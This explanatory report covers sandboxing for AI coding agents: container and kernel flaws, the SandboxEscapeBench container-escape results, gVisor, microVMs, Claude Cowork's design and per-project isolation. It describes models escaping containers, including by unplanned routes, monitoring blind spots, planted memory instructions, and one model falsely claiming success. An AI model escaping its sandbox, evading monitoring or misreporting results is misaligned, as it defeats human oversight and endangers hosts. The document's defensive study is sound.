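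A flaw from 2026 is much milder, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) rates it 3.3 out of 10. A malicious image could make runc delete files with one particular name on the host, or create a fixed set of links in a host folder. The attacker can't choose what the links contain, so the flaw falls well short of giving control over the host, but it still lets the container change files it should not be able to touch. According to the runc project's advisory, which appears in Docker's *CVE-2026-41579*, Docker users are safe because Docker adds a read-only layer that hides the malicious part of the image. Podman and containerd, two other container systems, do not add this layer.

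### Flaws in the kernel

A bug in how the kernel handles a system call may let a process in a container take control of the kernel, and so of the host. Namespaces, capabilities, seccomp and Landlock are kernel features, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them. A seccomp filter helps only if it blocks the system call that leads to the bug. Local sandboxes built with bubblewrap don't use runc and so avoid its flaws, but they are just as exposed to kernel flaws.

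The most serious recent case is CVE-2026-31431, nicknamed Copy Fail. Sophos' *Proof of concept exploit available for Linux Copy Fail CVE-2026-31431* (2026) lists its disclosure date as 29 April 2026 and its severity as 7.8 out of 10. The flaw lets an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file, even with read-only access. By altering a system program this way, the user can become root.

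UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026) describes a flaw that can let code in a container escape to the host and let customers who share a machine reach one another. Inspecting the disk may not reveal the change, because the flaw alters only the copy of a file in memory. Copy Fail is a particular problem for coding agents' default sandboxes, which allow broad reading but limited writing, because it lets code change files it only has permission to read.

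The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces the flaw to kernel version 4.14, from 2017. It went unnoticed for more than eight years, until Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis. By the day after disclosure, UCLA was passing on reports of real attacks. Sophos says working attack code was public and reportedly reliable on several major Linux distributions.

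### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape from containers. Each task gives a model a shell inside a container and asks it to read a secret string from a file on the host. A run counts as a success only if the model submits that string. A model's claim that it succeeded isn't enough, which matters because DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of the runs it failed.

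The container runs inside a virtual machine that acts as its host, so a model that escapes the container ends up in the virtual machine and not on the researchers' own computers.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Eight tasks involve dangerous permissions, including privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket and a writable host mount. Five involve flaws in runc or other software that manages containers, including CVE-2024-21626. The other five involve kernel flaws, such as Dirty COW from 2016 and Dirty Pipe from 2022. A security expert rated the tasks from level 1, which should take a specialist less than ten minutes, to level 5, which should take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of a task differed by more than two levels.

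The instructions told the model that it was helping a security company, could do anything necessary, and should escape to the host and retrieve the string. If the model stopped early, an automatic message told it to continue. The researchers planned five runs of each task for each model, with an initial budget of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

### Results at 2.5 million and 100 million tokens

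Among the nine models in the first round, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 40% to 60%, so the two are indistinguishable. The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, succeeded in 10%. No model succeeded at levels 4 or 5 in the first results. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, which would give a human supervisor little time to notice.

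The researchers later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of its runs and solved every task at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro succeeded in 68%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 66% and GPT-5.5 in 64%.

Sorting the task results by the cause of the weakness gives a clearer picture than the averages:

| Planted weakness | GPT-5 (2.5 million tokens) | Opus 4.5 (2.5 million) | Opus 4.6 (100 million) | Mythos Preview (100 million) |
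|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous permissions (8 tasks) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Runtime and management software (5 tasks) | 0% | 0% | 28% | 64% |
| Kernel (5 tasks) | 20% | 16% | 48% | 84% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 almost always escaped from containers with a dangerous permission, but never escaped through a flaw in runc or the software around it. Their overall scores were about one half mostly because eight of the 18 tasks involve permissions. In the first results, their only kernel successes came from Dirty Pipe, a task GPT-5 solved in all five runs. Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, a summary of the first round, therefore goes slightly too far in reporting that the models did not solve kernel-level exploits.

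The larger token budget makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress came from better models. In the first round, success rose steadily as runs used more tokens, so the older models might also have done better with 100 million. Even with the same larger budget, Mythos Preview scored well above Opus 4.6 on software flaws, although both had nearly perfect scores on dangerous permissions.

Three different scores have been reported for Opus 4.5. The first results gave 0.49. A later table gives 0.52 because it counts fewer runs, apparently after errors interrupted some, and includes two successes in a level 5 task. The written update gives 56% and describes it as a share of samples, but it is probably the share of tasks solved at least once, which was ten of 18 in the later table. The 100% for Mythos Preview is also a share of tasks solved at least once. The comparable figures for Opus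 4.5 and Mythos Preview are therefore 56% and 100% for tasks, or 0.52 and 0.84 for runs, and the difference in budget affects both comparisons.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures were runs in which the model crashed its own sandbox during an attempted attack and could no longer run commands. These failures are weak evidence about whether the model could have escaped with a more careful attempt. Seven of them were at level 4, where the model succeeded in only 30% of runs, compared with 87% at level 5, which is supposed to be harder. The researchers counted crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent. That seems reasonable for a closely watched server, but a developer running the agent on a laptop might simply restart the container and try again.

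Some models also escaped in ways the researchers had not planned. In two cases, a model reached the virtual machine over the network and logged in with publicly known default credentials. In two others, a model ignored the planted kernel flaw and used an easier one in the same old kernel. One of those was Opus 4.5, on the same level 5 task for which the later table lists two successes by that model, so those successes may have come from the easier flaw. The researchers closed the unplanned routes. These cases show that fixing one known flaw in an old kernel may achieve little if the kernel has others, and that a weak password on the host can let a model escape even a carefully configured container.

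### What the scores cannot measure

The probability of an escape in ordinary use is roughly *w* × *a* × *s*, where *w* is the probability that the container has a usable weakness, *a* is the probability that the agent tries to get out, and *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. SandboxEscapeBench estimates only *s*, because it plants a weakness in every task, which sets *w* to 1, and tells the model to escape, which pushes *a* close to 1.

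Suppose that 5% of developers have a dangerous permission in their containers (*w*), that an agent tries to escape in 1% of sessions (*a*), and that such attempts always succeed (*s* = 1). The average risk is then one escape in 2,000 sessions. This risk falls entirely on the developers with the dangerous permission, who each have a 63% chance of at least one escape over 100 sessions. The values of *w* and *a* are invented, but in the benchmark *s* was close to 1 for dangerous permissions and a capable model.

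The estimate of *s* also depends partly on the model's willingness. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.27, far below the older GPT-5, and the researchers suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills. But GPT-5.2 also gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained language that resembled a refusal, so its low score could reflect reluctance as much as inability. An attacker who overcame that reluctance might get better results than the benchmark recorded.

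Monitoring was minimal, so the scores don't measure how often a defender would have noticed and stopped an attempt. An alarm that went off whenever a process touched the Docker socket might catch some of the simplest escapes. The benchmark also didn't include breaking out of the virtual machine as a task. In the runs with the larger budget, 18 crashes made the virtual machine unresponsive, but a crash doesn't give the model access to the computer underneath.

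Help Net Security reports that every successful escape in the first round relied on a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Some models may have memorised published descriptions of these flaws during training. One had memorised where to find the public login key that it used for an unplanned escape. The researchers have kept a private set of tasks for the institute's own tests, which should make memorised answers less useful.

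Some of the study's limits may instead cause its results to understate what the models can do. The researchers used a simple agent without web search, a structured planner or memory that lasts between runs, and they note that a more sophisticated design might perform better. Performance also rose with the token budget, so a model that failed at one budget might succeed at a larger one.

### Patching and unknown flaws

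The 18 weaknesses in the benchmark are arguably avoidable. The developers of runc and the kernel have already fixed the software flaws in the tasks. A developer who installs those updates, avoids privileged mode, mounts only the project folder and keeps the Docker socket out of the container would face none of the weaknesses.

Dangerous permissions were the easiest way for every leading model to escape a container, so removing them is probably the most valuable thing a developer can do to prevent escapes. It requires no new software. The main difficulty is that people grant these permissions to get work done, and an agent trying to fix a failing test may need the same permission that makes the container unsafe.

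The reply is weaker for software flaws, because updates take time. The process worked well for Sarai's three flaws. Vendors received the details on 16 October 2025, and Ubuntu published its fixes on 4 November, the day before Sarai's public announcement. But attacks using Copy Fail were reported within a day. Low-rated flaws can also stay unfixed for a while. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* lists the mild runc flaw of 2026 as fixed in development versions but still present in two released versions, bookworm and trixie.

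Suppose researchers disclose three serious flaws a year and a developer installs each fix after ten days. The developer's laptop is then open to publicly known attacks for 30 days a year, or about 8% of the time. Installing fixes within two days would reduce this to less than 2%. A kernel fix also usually requires a restart, which a developer with ten projects open may put off. These delays are more worrying given the benchmark result that Mythos Preview could turn most of the known kernel flaws into working escapes. Attackers with such a model would need less skill to attack unpatched machines.

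Updates don't protect against flaws that nobody has reported. On 28 April 2026, the day before Copy Fail was disclosed, a developer could have installed every available update and still had a vulnerable kernel. Sarai likewise reports that the hiding and redirection flaws affected all known versions of runc. User namespaces, rootless containers and strict seccomp filters can block some unknown flaws, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones.

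How much container escape matters depends on who might attack. Someone who knows of an unreported kernel flaw has a reason to save it for valuable targets, since each use risks revealing it. A single developer's laptop is rarely worth that risk, but a hosting company that runs code for thousands of strangers is a much better target. AI-assisted analysis could make such flaws easier to find and give attackers less reason to save them, although one discovery like Copy Fail does not establish a trend.

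A well-configured, up-to-date container is therefore a reasonable defence against an agent that makes mistakes or looks for an easy way around an obstacle. It is weaker against a skilled attacker, because a single unknown flaw in the shared kernel can expose everything on the host. The benchmark paper advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default and to add stronger isolation, such as a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

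## Separate kernels: gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines

Code in a container makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. Blocking more of those calls would reduce the risk, but a filter strict enough to close off most of the kernel would break many programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224 different system calls to run without problems.

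Stronger sandboxes put another kernel between the code and the host. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs that kernel as an ordinary program. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, called the guest, and uses processor features to separate it from the host. A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the usual virtual hardware, so it starts quickly and needs little memory.

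### How gVisor answers system calls

gVisor's kernel is a program called the Sentry. When a program in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to the Sentry. Since 2023 the default way to do this has used seccomp, the same Linux feature that Docker uses as a filter. According to Shayon, the Sentry reimplements around 200 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

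The Sentry handles many requests entirely with its own code. It can't open the host's files directly, so it sends requests to open them to a separate process called the Gofer. The Sentry uses only about 70 of the host's system calls.

Shayon writes that a bug in the Linux kernel's input/output code would expose Docker containers but not a gVisor sandbox. That is mostly right, although a bug in one of the 70 or so system calls the Sentry can still make could matter if an attacker took over the Sentry. The Sentry has also had security flaws. gVisor's developers expect a small kernel to be easier to secure than all of Linux.

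Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service. Each session has a temporary file system and no access to the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another.

### How a microVM uses the processor

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Lambda originally used containers to separate each customer's programs from one another, but it never put two customers in the same virtual machine. Amazon wanted virtual-machine isolation for every program without the usual overhead, and has run Lambda workloads on Firecracker since 2018.

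The processor translates every memory address the guest uses through tables that the host controls. The guest's kernel can manage its own memory, but none of its addresses lead to the host's memory. KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor, manages these processor features. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that sets up the virtual machine and imitates its hardware.

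Firecracker emulates only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, and has about 50,000 lines of code. QEMU, a widely used monitor for full virtual machines, emulates more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines. Both also depend on KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines.

Amazon's engineers planned for a guest taking over Firecracker. Before the guest starts, a helper program called the jailer sandboxes each Firecracker process using namespaces and a seccomp filter. The filter allows 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. QEMU can need up to 270 system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu release that researchers examined. An attacker who takes over an unconfined QEMU process can therefore reach much of the host's kernel, so a full virtual machine is not automatically safer than a microVM.

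### One file request through three sandboxes

Suppose the tests in the first project on the ten-project laptop try to open a data file.

When a program in a container requests data, the host's kernel handles the whole request, from checking it to finding the data. To escape the container, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in the kernel code that the container can reach.

In gVisor, the Sentry receives the request and looks up the file in its own view of the file system. If the file is on the host, the Sentry requests it from the Gofer, which requests it from the host's kernel. An attacker would first have to find a flaw in the Sentry, and then reach the host through the Gofer or the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

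In a Firecracker microVM, the guest's kernel looks up the file's path and checks permissions. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the kernel requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk. The processor pauses the guest, KVM passes the request to Firecracker, and Firecracker reads those blocks from a disk image on the host without ever handling the file's name.

An attacker would probably start with the guest's kernel. Copy Fail, the 2026 Linux flaw that gives ordinary users root, would normally give the attacker root only inside the microVM. To get out, the attacker would also need a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor. An attacker who exploited a flaw in Firecracker would still be inside the jailer's sandbox. A flaw in KVM could be worse, because KVM is part of the host's kernel, so the jailer's restrictions would no longer help.

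Agache and colleagues gave the guest a virtual disk instead of access to a host folder because file systems are large and complex, and exposing only numbered blocks keeps the guest away from much of the host's file-system code. However, a developer and a coding agent usually need to see each other's changes as they work, which requires a shared folder and a component on the host that opens files at the guest's request. Anthropic warns that such a component can mistakenly check whether access is allowed before finding out where a link leads. A link inside the shared folder can point to a file outside it.

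### Start-up time, memory and speed

The Firecracker paper measured version 0.20 on a large server in 2020, so its results are historical. Firecracker started application code in less than 125 milliseconds. It used about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine on top of the memory assigned to the guest, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. Neither figure includes the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the memory assigned to the guest, so running a separate kernel uses more than 3 MB.

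QEMU took about twice as long to boot as a Firecracker process that was already configured. The guest kernel made a bigger difference. Ubuntu's standard kernel added about 900 milliseconds, partly because it searched for old hardware that Firecracker doesn't emulate.

Even 125 milliseconds is too slow for Lambda when a customer is waiting, so Amazon keeps some microVMs already running. The average number of spares it needs is λ × *W*, where λ is the number of new microVMs per second and *W* is the number of seconds each takes to create. At eight per second, Amazon needs 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare. If each took two seconds, it would need 16. Another way to save time is to boot a virtual machine once, install the necessary software, save its complete state and restore copies. A developer who starts one sandbox for a morning's work would hardly notice any of these delays.

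Disk access was Firecracker's weakest result. The server could perform more than 340,000 small reads per second, but a guest reached only about 13,000 because Firecracker handled requests one at a time. The engineers expected to remove this limit. Coding agents often install packages made up of thousands of small files, but many programs read files one after another, so the limit affects them less. In a test with one read at a time, Firecracker added only about 49 microseconds per read at the slow end of the range, so 10,000 reads would take about half a second longer. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits per second, a third of the host's speed but far more than most internet connections can carry.

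Shayon describes gVisor's overhead but does not measure it. gVisor takes extra time to intercept each system call, so programs that constantly read and write data slow down most. Short scripts and tests usually run well enough.

In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a writer from the Docker Captain programme built the same website on a laptop's ordinary Docker installation and in Docker Sandboxes, the company's microVM product for coding agents. The ordinary build took 1 minute 45 seconds and the sandboxed one 1 minute 29 seconds. The post concludes that the microVM adds essentially no overhead to a build.

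The result can't support that conclusion in general, because it is one pair of timings from a laptop that was apparently a Mac with an Apple processor. On a Mac, as Shayon explains, Docker already runs all ordinary containers inside one shared Linux virtual machine, so the test probably compared one virtual machine with another. It does suggest that Mac users who switch to Docker Sandboxes need not expect slower builds. An independent test on a Linux host, where ordinary containers run without a virtual machine, would better measure the extra kernel's overhead.

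The table compares the main designs, using the 2020 figures for Firecracker and QEMU:

| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM | Full virtual machine with QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the program | The host's | The Sentry | The guest's own | The guest's own |
| Main code left to attack | Host kernel, through about 300 system calls | Sentry and Gofer, then the host kernel | KVM and about 50,000 lines of Firecracker | KVM and over 1.4 million lines of QEMU |
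| Cost | Very low | Extra time for each system call | About 3 MB plus the guest kernel; boots in about an eighth of a second | About 131 MB plus the guest kernel; slower to boot |
| Compatibility | Most Linux programs | Linux programs that need only the calls the Sentry supports | Nearly all Linux programs, but not Windows or programs that need a graphics card | Many operating systems and devices |

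### Docker Sandboxes and the private Docker service

Docker Sandboxes lets a coding agent use Docker without access to the host's Docker socket. Each agent has a microVM with a private Docker daemon. The agent can build images and start containers as usual, but its daemon doesn't control any containers on the host.

The agent has root access inside the microVM. If it starts a privileged container there, it gains control only of the microVM, which it already had. Docker reasons that the agent needs to install software, so the design confines the effects of its actions to the microVM instead of restricting what it can do there.

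On the ten-project laptop, the first project's folder appears in the microVM at the same path as on the host, and changes on either side show up on the other. The agent can't access the other nine projects unless the developer shares them too. The microVM doesn't protect the shared folder, because the agent has to change files there to do its work.

Separate daemons use more storage. Docker says that sandboxes don't share downloaded image data, so ten sandboxes that each need the same 2 GB image would store 20 GB. Deleting a sandbox also deletes its images. Software can be incompatible with the sandbox, too. In the website test, one library assumed 4 KB memory pages, but the sandbox used 16 KB pages. The build produced all 354 web pages and then reported a failure, and the author spent 30 minutes finding the cause.

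Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, so Firecracker's speed and security record don't apply to it. The monitor uses the hypervisor features of macOS, Windows or Linux, which other products also rely on, but Docker's own code is newer and deserves independent scrutiny. Anthropic reports that established hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in its products, but that a network proxy it built itself failed and let data out.

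### Claude Cowork and the agent loop

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that does not depend on their approval. The first version ran inside a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. It could access the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder, but no other files on the host.

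Cowork's orchestrator, which runs the agent loop, was originally also inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could exempt a command from isolation. Claude Code's orchestrator runs outside the sandbox and can let a command run unsandboxed.

The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, and the user had no assistant to help fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the cause even when the virtual machine fails.

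Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts which files and network connections are available to code the agent runs. That holds for shell commands, provided the loop always sends them to the virtual machine. But the loop also processes output from the model and from tools, some of which an attacker may have written. An attacker who exploited a flaw in that processing could now affect the host directly, whereas in the original design they would still have been inside the virtual machine.

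Anthropic also moved local tool servers from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and updates could break them, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. On the ten-project laptop, a malicious tool server could therefore read the SSH key even though the agent's shell commands could not.

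Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the guest's kernel, so they would keep working if an attacker became root in the virtual machine. The guest enforces the other four. Users also control how much damage is possible through the folders they share. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option protects against the simplest destructive mistakes, but an agent could presumably still overwrite a file with useless content.

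### Flaws, side channels and graphics cards

Code can also escape from a virtual machine, though Shayon describes the flaws that allow this as rare and highly prized. The SandboxEscapeBench scores cover only container escapes, so they don't show how often a capable model could find and use such a flaw.

Side channels let a program infer secrets from the effects of other programs on shared hardware, such as small differences in how long a memory read takes. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown made such attacks possible. A separate kernel doesn't remove side channels, because the host and the guest still share the processor. Agache and colleagues say that no single layer can stop all of these attacks. Amazon's defences include turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two tasks share a processor core at the same time, and not merging identical pieces of memory that belong to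 different guests. These measures reduce speed and increase memory use to some extent. Firecracker doesn't address attacks that measure power use or temperature.

Alex Zenla, founder of Edera, which sells hypervisor-based isolation, told LinuxInsider that Edera eliminates side-channel attacks between customers because every workload has its own kernel. This claim is too strong because the flaws are in the hardware. Zenla also mentions assigning customers to particular processor cores, a more convincing defence that Amazon used on its older Lambda servers. Side channels are probably a minor concern on a developer's laptop, since an attacker can usually find an easier way to steal a key. They matter more to a hosting company whose customers share processors.

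Graphics cards are harder to support in sandboxes that run AI models. Firecracker leaves out graphics-card support to stay small. QEMU can use passthrough, which gives a guest direct control of a physical card, and so can Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor that shares code with Firecracker. The guest gets nearly full performance, but the card is a complex device that can read and write memory by itself, so a hardware unit called the IOMMU has to confine it to the guest's memory.

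Zenla claims that graphics card security is about a decade behind CPU security, and points out that many graphics drivers are large, closed-source programs that run with full kernel privileges. A flaw in such a driver on the host could expose all of the host's memory. Passthrough moves the driver into the guest, which limits the damage from a driver flaw but makes the host's security depend on the card and the IOMMU. Edera sells a product for this problem, so its ten-year estimate needs independent confirmation. A coding agent that only edits and tests ordinary software can avoid the problem by running in a sandbox without a graphics card.

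Guests can also interfere with one another through shared disks and network cards. Firecracker can limit how much data and how many requests each guest sends to them, so one busy guest can't slow down all the others. These limits protect performance but don't prevent attacks on the virtual devices.

### Security software and the NCSC's advice

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. It showed only one hypervisor process, whatever the agent was doing. Firecracker has a similar limit. An administrator can see each microVM in the host's process list and stop it with an ordinary command, but the list doesn't show the programs inside.

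Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, and concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A company could install monitoring software in the guest, but an agent with root rights there, as in Docker Sandboxes, could switch it off. Cowork's newer design may help a little, because a loop on the host could record each command before sending it to the virtual machine, and code in the guest couldn't erase that record. The record still wouldn't show what a program did after it started.

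The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it says that agents should always run in a sandbox. Its scale for compute isolation runs from sharing a machine with other work, without any isolation, to running on dedicated hardware. A virtual machine would presumably fall between the two. Dedicated hardware would remove most side channels between an agent and other people's work, which a hypervisor alone can't do. For especially risky tasks, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

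The NCSC also warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in their sandboxes, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, run the agent, its supporting systems and the model in separate environments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an earlier guide that the NCSC wrote with other agencies, advises never giving agents broad or unrestricted access. A developer who shares the whole home folder with a microVM would be ignoring that advice, even though the microVM strongly isolates everything else.

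Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to examine an agent's actions both in near real time and afterwards. Cowork's log exports only allow examination afterwards. The agency also says an organisation must be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending its process. In Cowork's current design, shutting down the virtual machine stops only the code inside it, so an administrator must also stop the agent loop and any tool servers on the host.

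## One environment per project

A virtual machine protects the host from the code inside it, but it doesn't protect projects in the same virtual machine from one another. Per-project isolation means that each project has its own files, processes, credentials, caches and saved state, and that code running for one project can't read, change or use what belongs to another.

Isolating a project means separating its processes, credentials, caches and saved state as well as its files. A program that can inspect another project's running server may find passwords in its memory. A credential that works for two projects connects them through any server that accepts it, even if their folders are separate. Caches, such as a store of downloaded packages, and saved state, such as an agent's notes and session history, are easier to overlook. If code in one project can write to a place that another project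 later reads, an attacker can move from the first to the second even if they never run at the same time.

A developer can check the isolation between two projects by assuming that an attacker fully controls the first project's environment and listing what the attacker could then do to the second. The list should be empty apart from attacks on the sandbox itself.

### Virtual environments and worktrees

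A Python virtual environment is a folder with its own set of installed packages. Activating it changes which copy of Python and which packages the shell finds first, so the first project can use a new version of a library while the second stays on an old one. The programs still run under the developer's account, so a script in the first project's virtual environment can open the second project's files, or the SSH key, by using their paths.

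A git worktree is an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. Each worktree has a different branch open, so two agents can work on the same project without overwriting each other's edits. But all worktrees of a repository share its history and, by default, its Git settings, so an agent in one worktree can damage another's branches. Putting a worktree in a container doesn't fully solve this, because Git needs the main repository's data to save a commit, and mounting that data as writable gives the agent access to every branch. A separate clone, a complete copy of the repository, avoids the problem but takes more disk space and requires an extra step to bring the changes back.

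Both tools are useful for preventing accidental conflicts between versions or branches. Neither reduces the agent's ambient authority.

### What a development container separates

A development container, or dev container, is usually a Docker container defined by a project's own configuration files. A code editor connects to it, so the developer edits files as usual while the terminal and build tools run in the container. In the setup that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, the agent runs there too and, as in any container, can access only the projects that the developer mounts. The container also has its own home folder. Rebuilding the container deletes that folder, including any harmful line in a shell start-up file there.

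Mounts partly undo the container's isolation. The project folder is mounted from the host, so a file that the agent deletes there is immediately gone from the host too. Developers also tend to want the agent to stay signed in after a rebuild, so Anthropic stores the agent's login token, settings and session history in a named volume, a storage area that Docker keeps when it replaces the container. If the developer uses the same volume name everywhere, all ten containers write to the same volume. Anthropic's reference configuration adds an identifier to the name so that each project gets its own volume, which means the developer has to sign in once per project.

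Anthropic advises against mounting the SSH folder or cloud credential files in the container. A developer could follow that advice and still let every container use the same SSH key. Microsoft's *Sharing Git credentials with your container* explains that the Dev Containers extension for the VS Code editor copies the developer's Git settings into the container, reuses logins from the host's credential helper, and automatically forwards the SSH agent if one is running. An SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds keys and uses them to log in at other programs' request. Code in the container can't copy the key through the SSH agent, but while it is connected to the agent, it can log in to any server that accepts the key.

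DevPod's *Reuse local credentials* describes similar automatic forwarding in another tool for dev containers, where users can turn off credential injection. DevPod calls the forwarding a safe way to reuse credentials. That is reasonable for the key file, but forwarding doesn't protect the repositories that the key gives access to.

### Expected loss for ten projects

To illustrate the value of separation with invented numbers, suppose each of the ten projects on the laptop has an independent 2% chance of being compromised each year, and each project is worth one unit. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%.

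If all ten projects share an environment and one compromise loses everything, the expected loss is 18.3% × 10, or about 1.83 units a year. With full separation, each compromise loses only one unit, so the expected loss is 10 × 2% × 1 = 0.2 units a year.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of at least one compromise | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One environment for all ten projects | 18.3% | 1.83 units |
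| Ten separate environments | 18.3% | 0.20 units |
| Ten environments, one SSH key that exposes everything | 18.3% | 1.83 units |
| Ten environments, one SSH key that exposes half of each project's value | 18.3% | 1.01 units |

The chance of a compromise is the same in every row, but the number of projects lost differs. With full separation, the developer has a 16.7% chance of losing exactly one project and a 1.6% chance of losing two or more. In the shared environment, the developer has an 18.3% chance of losing all ten.

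The SSH key cancels the benefit even if no code escapes its container. An attacker who compromises one project can use the key to log in to the repository host and copy or change the code of the other nine. If the key exposes only a share *s* of each project's value, the expected loss is about 0.2 + 1.63*s*, so exposing even a tenth of the value would raise the loss from 0.2 to about 0.36. Giving each project a token that works only for its own repository would bring the loss back to 0.2.

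Separation might also raise the 2% risk per project. Anthropic points out that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and a developer who trusts the containers may stop reading prompts. If that tripled each project's risk to 6%, the chance of at least one compromise would rise to 46%, but the expected loss would be 0.6 units, about a third of the expected loss in the shared environment. The risk per project would have to rise about ninefold before the two expected losses were equal.

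The assumption that projects are compromised independently is more doubtful. Projects often depend on the same popular packages, so one poisoned release could reach all ten in the same week. Adding a 1% yearly chance of such an event raises the expected loss from 0.2 to about 0.3 units with full separation, and to about 1.9 units in the shared environment. The assumption that one compromise loses everything fits attackers better than honest mistakes, so separation helps most against attackers.

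### Projects that overlap

The laptop example has ten tidy projects. Real projects share code, tools and people, so the developer has to decide where one ends.

A monorepo holds many projects in a single repository, so treating it as one project would put them all in the same environment. It is better for the sandbox to make only the current task's folder writable and the rest of the repository read-only. The agent can then build against common libraries without changing them. It still needs somewhere to save commits, so it should work in its own clone and return its work as a proposed change, which the repository host can hold for review if it affects other folders. The main drawback is that changes to a common library need wider permission or a separate task. The agent can also still read all the source code, which may be unacceptable if some of it is secret. If the projects all use the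 same production credentials, separating their folders achieves little unless each project also gets its own.

A task can also span two repositories, such as a change to a server and to the app that uses it. The developer should then isolate the task as a whole, by creating a temporary environment with both repositories and deleting it afterwards. If the agent only needs to consult one of them, the developer can mount that one as read-only. In the invented example, joining two projects for a year would add about 0.04 units to the expected loss, and joining them for a week would add less than 0.001. The bigger risk is that these environments remain after the task ends. If one joins the server to the app and another joins the app to the website, an attacker may be able to move from the server to the website through the app.

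Package managers cache downloads so that they don't have to fetch the same package again. If ten projects can all write to the same cache, a compromised agent in one can replace a package that the other nine later install. Some package managers check cached files against a known checksum and would detect the change, but a developer would have to confirm that for every tool in use. Projects should be able to read a common cache but not write to it. A trusted process outside the sandboxes fills the cache, and anything new that a project downloads goes into its own private layer. Somebody then has to keep the common cache up to date. Ten fully private caches are simpler but, like ten private Docker services, store many copies of the same data. A package service on the network creates the same risk as a shared cache if agents in separate environments can write to it.

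Agent memory carries information between sessions and between projects. Anthropic warns that planted instructions can end up in product memory, an instruction file or the saved state of a scheduled agent, and that the agent then reloads them every time it starts. If all ten projects share one memory, instructions from a web page the agent read for the first project could influence its work on the tenth a month later. Even without an attacker, notes about one client's system could turn up in another client's code.

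Each project should therefore have its own memory, and the agent should be able to read but not change preferences that apply everywhere. The user would then have to enter those preferences by hand, and the agent would have to learn the same lesson separately in each project. Current tools don't always make this separation easy. For example, Anthropic tells users who want to run all of Claude Code in its sandbox runtime to allow writes to the agent's main configuration folder, which all projects on the computer share by default.

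### Disposable and persistent environments

A disposable environment starts from a known image, runs one task or session and is then deleted. A persistent one keeps its installed tools, caches and logins for weeks or months. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code, secrets and other valuable material don't build up in it. Suppose a developer gives the agent a new temporary token each month and never removes the old ones. After a year, an attacker who gets into a persistent environment could find 12 tokens, some probably still valid, whereas a disposable environment would contain only what the current task needed.

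Deleting the environment also removes any program that an attacker installed to stay in control. It doesn't undo effects outside the environment, such as a commit to a remote repository or a change to a folder that the developer mounted from the host. The next environment can also be compromised if it starts from the same poisoned image or loads the same memory.

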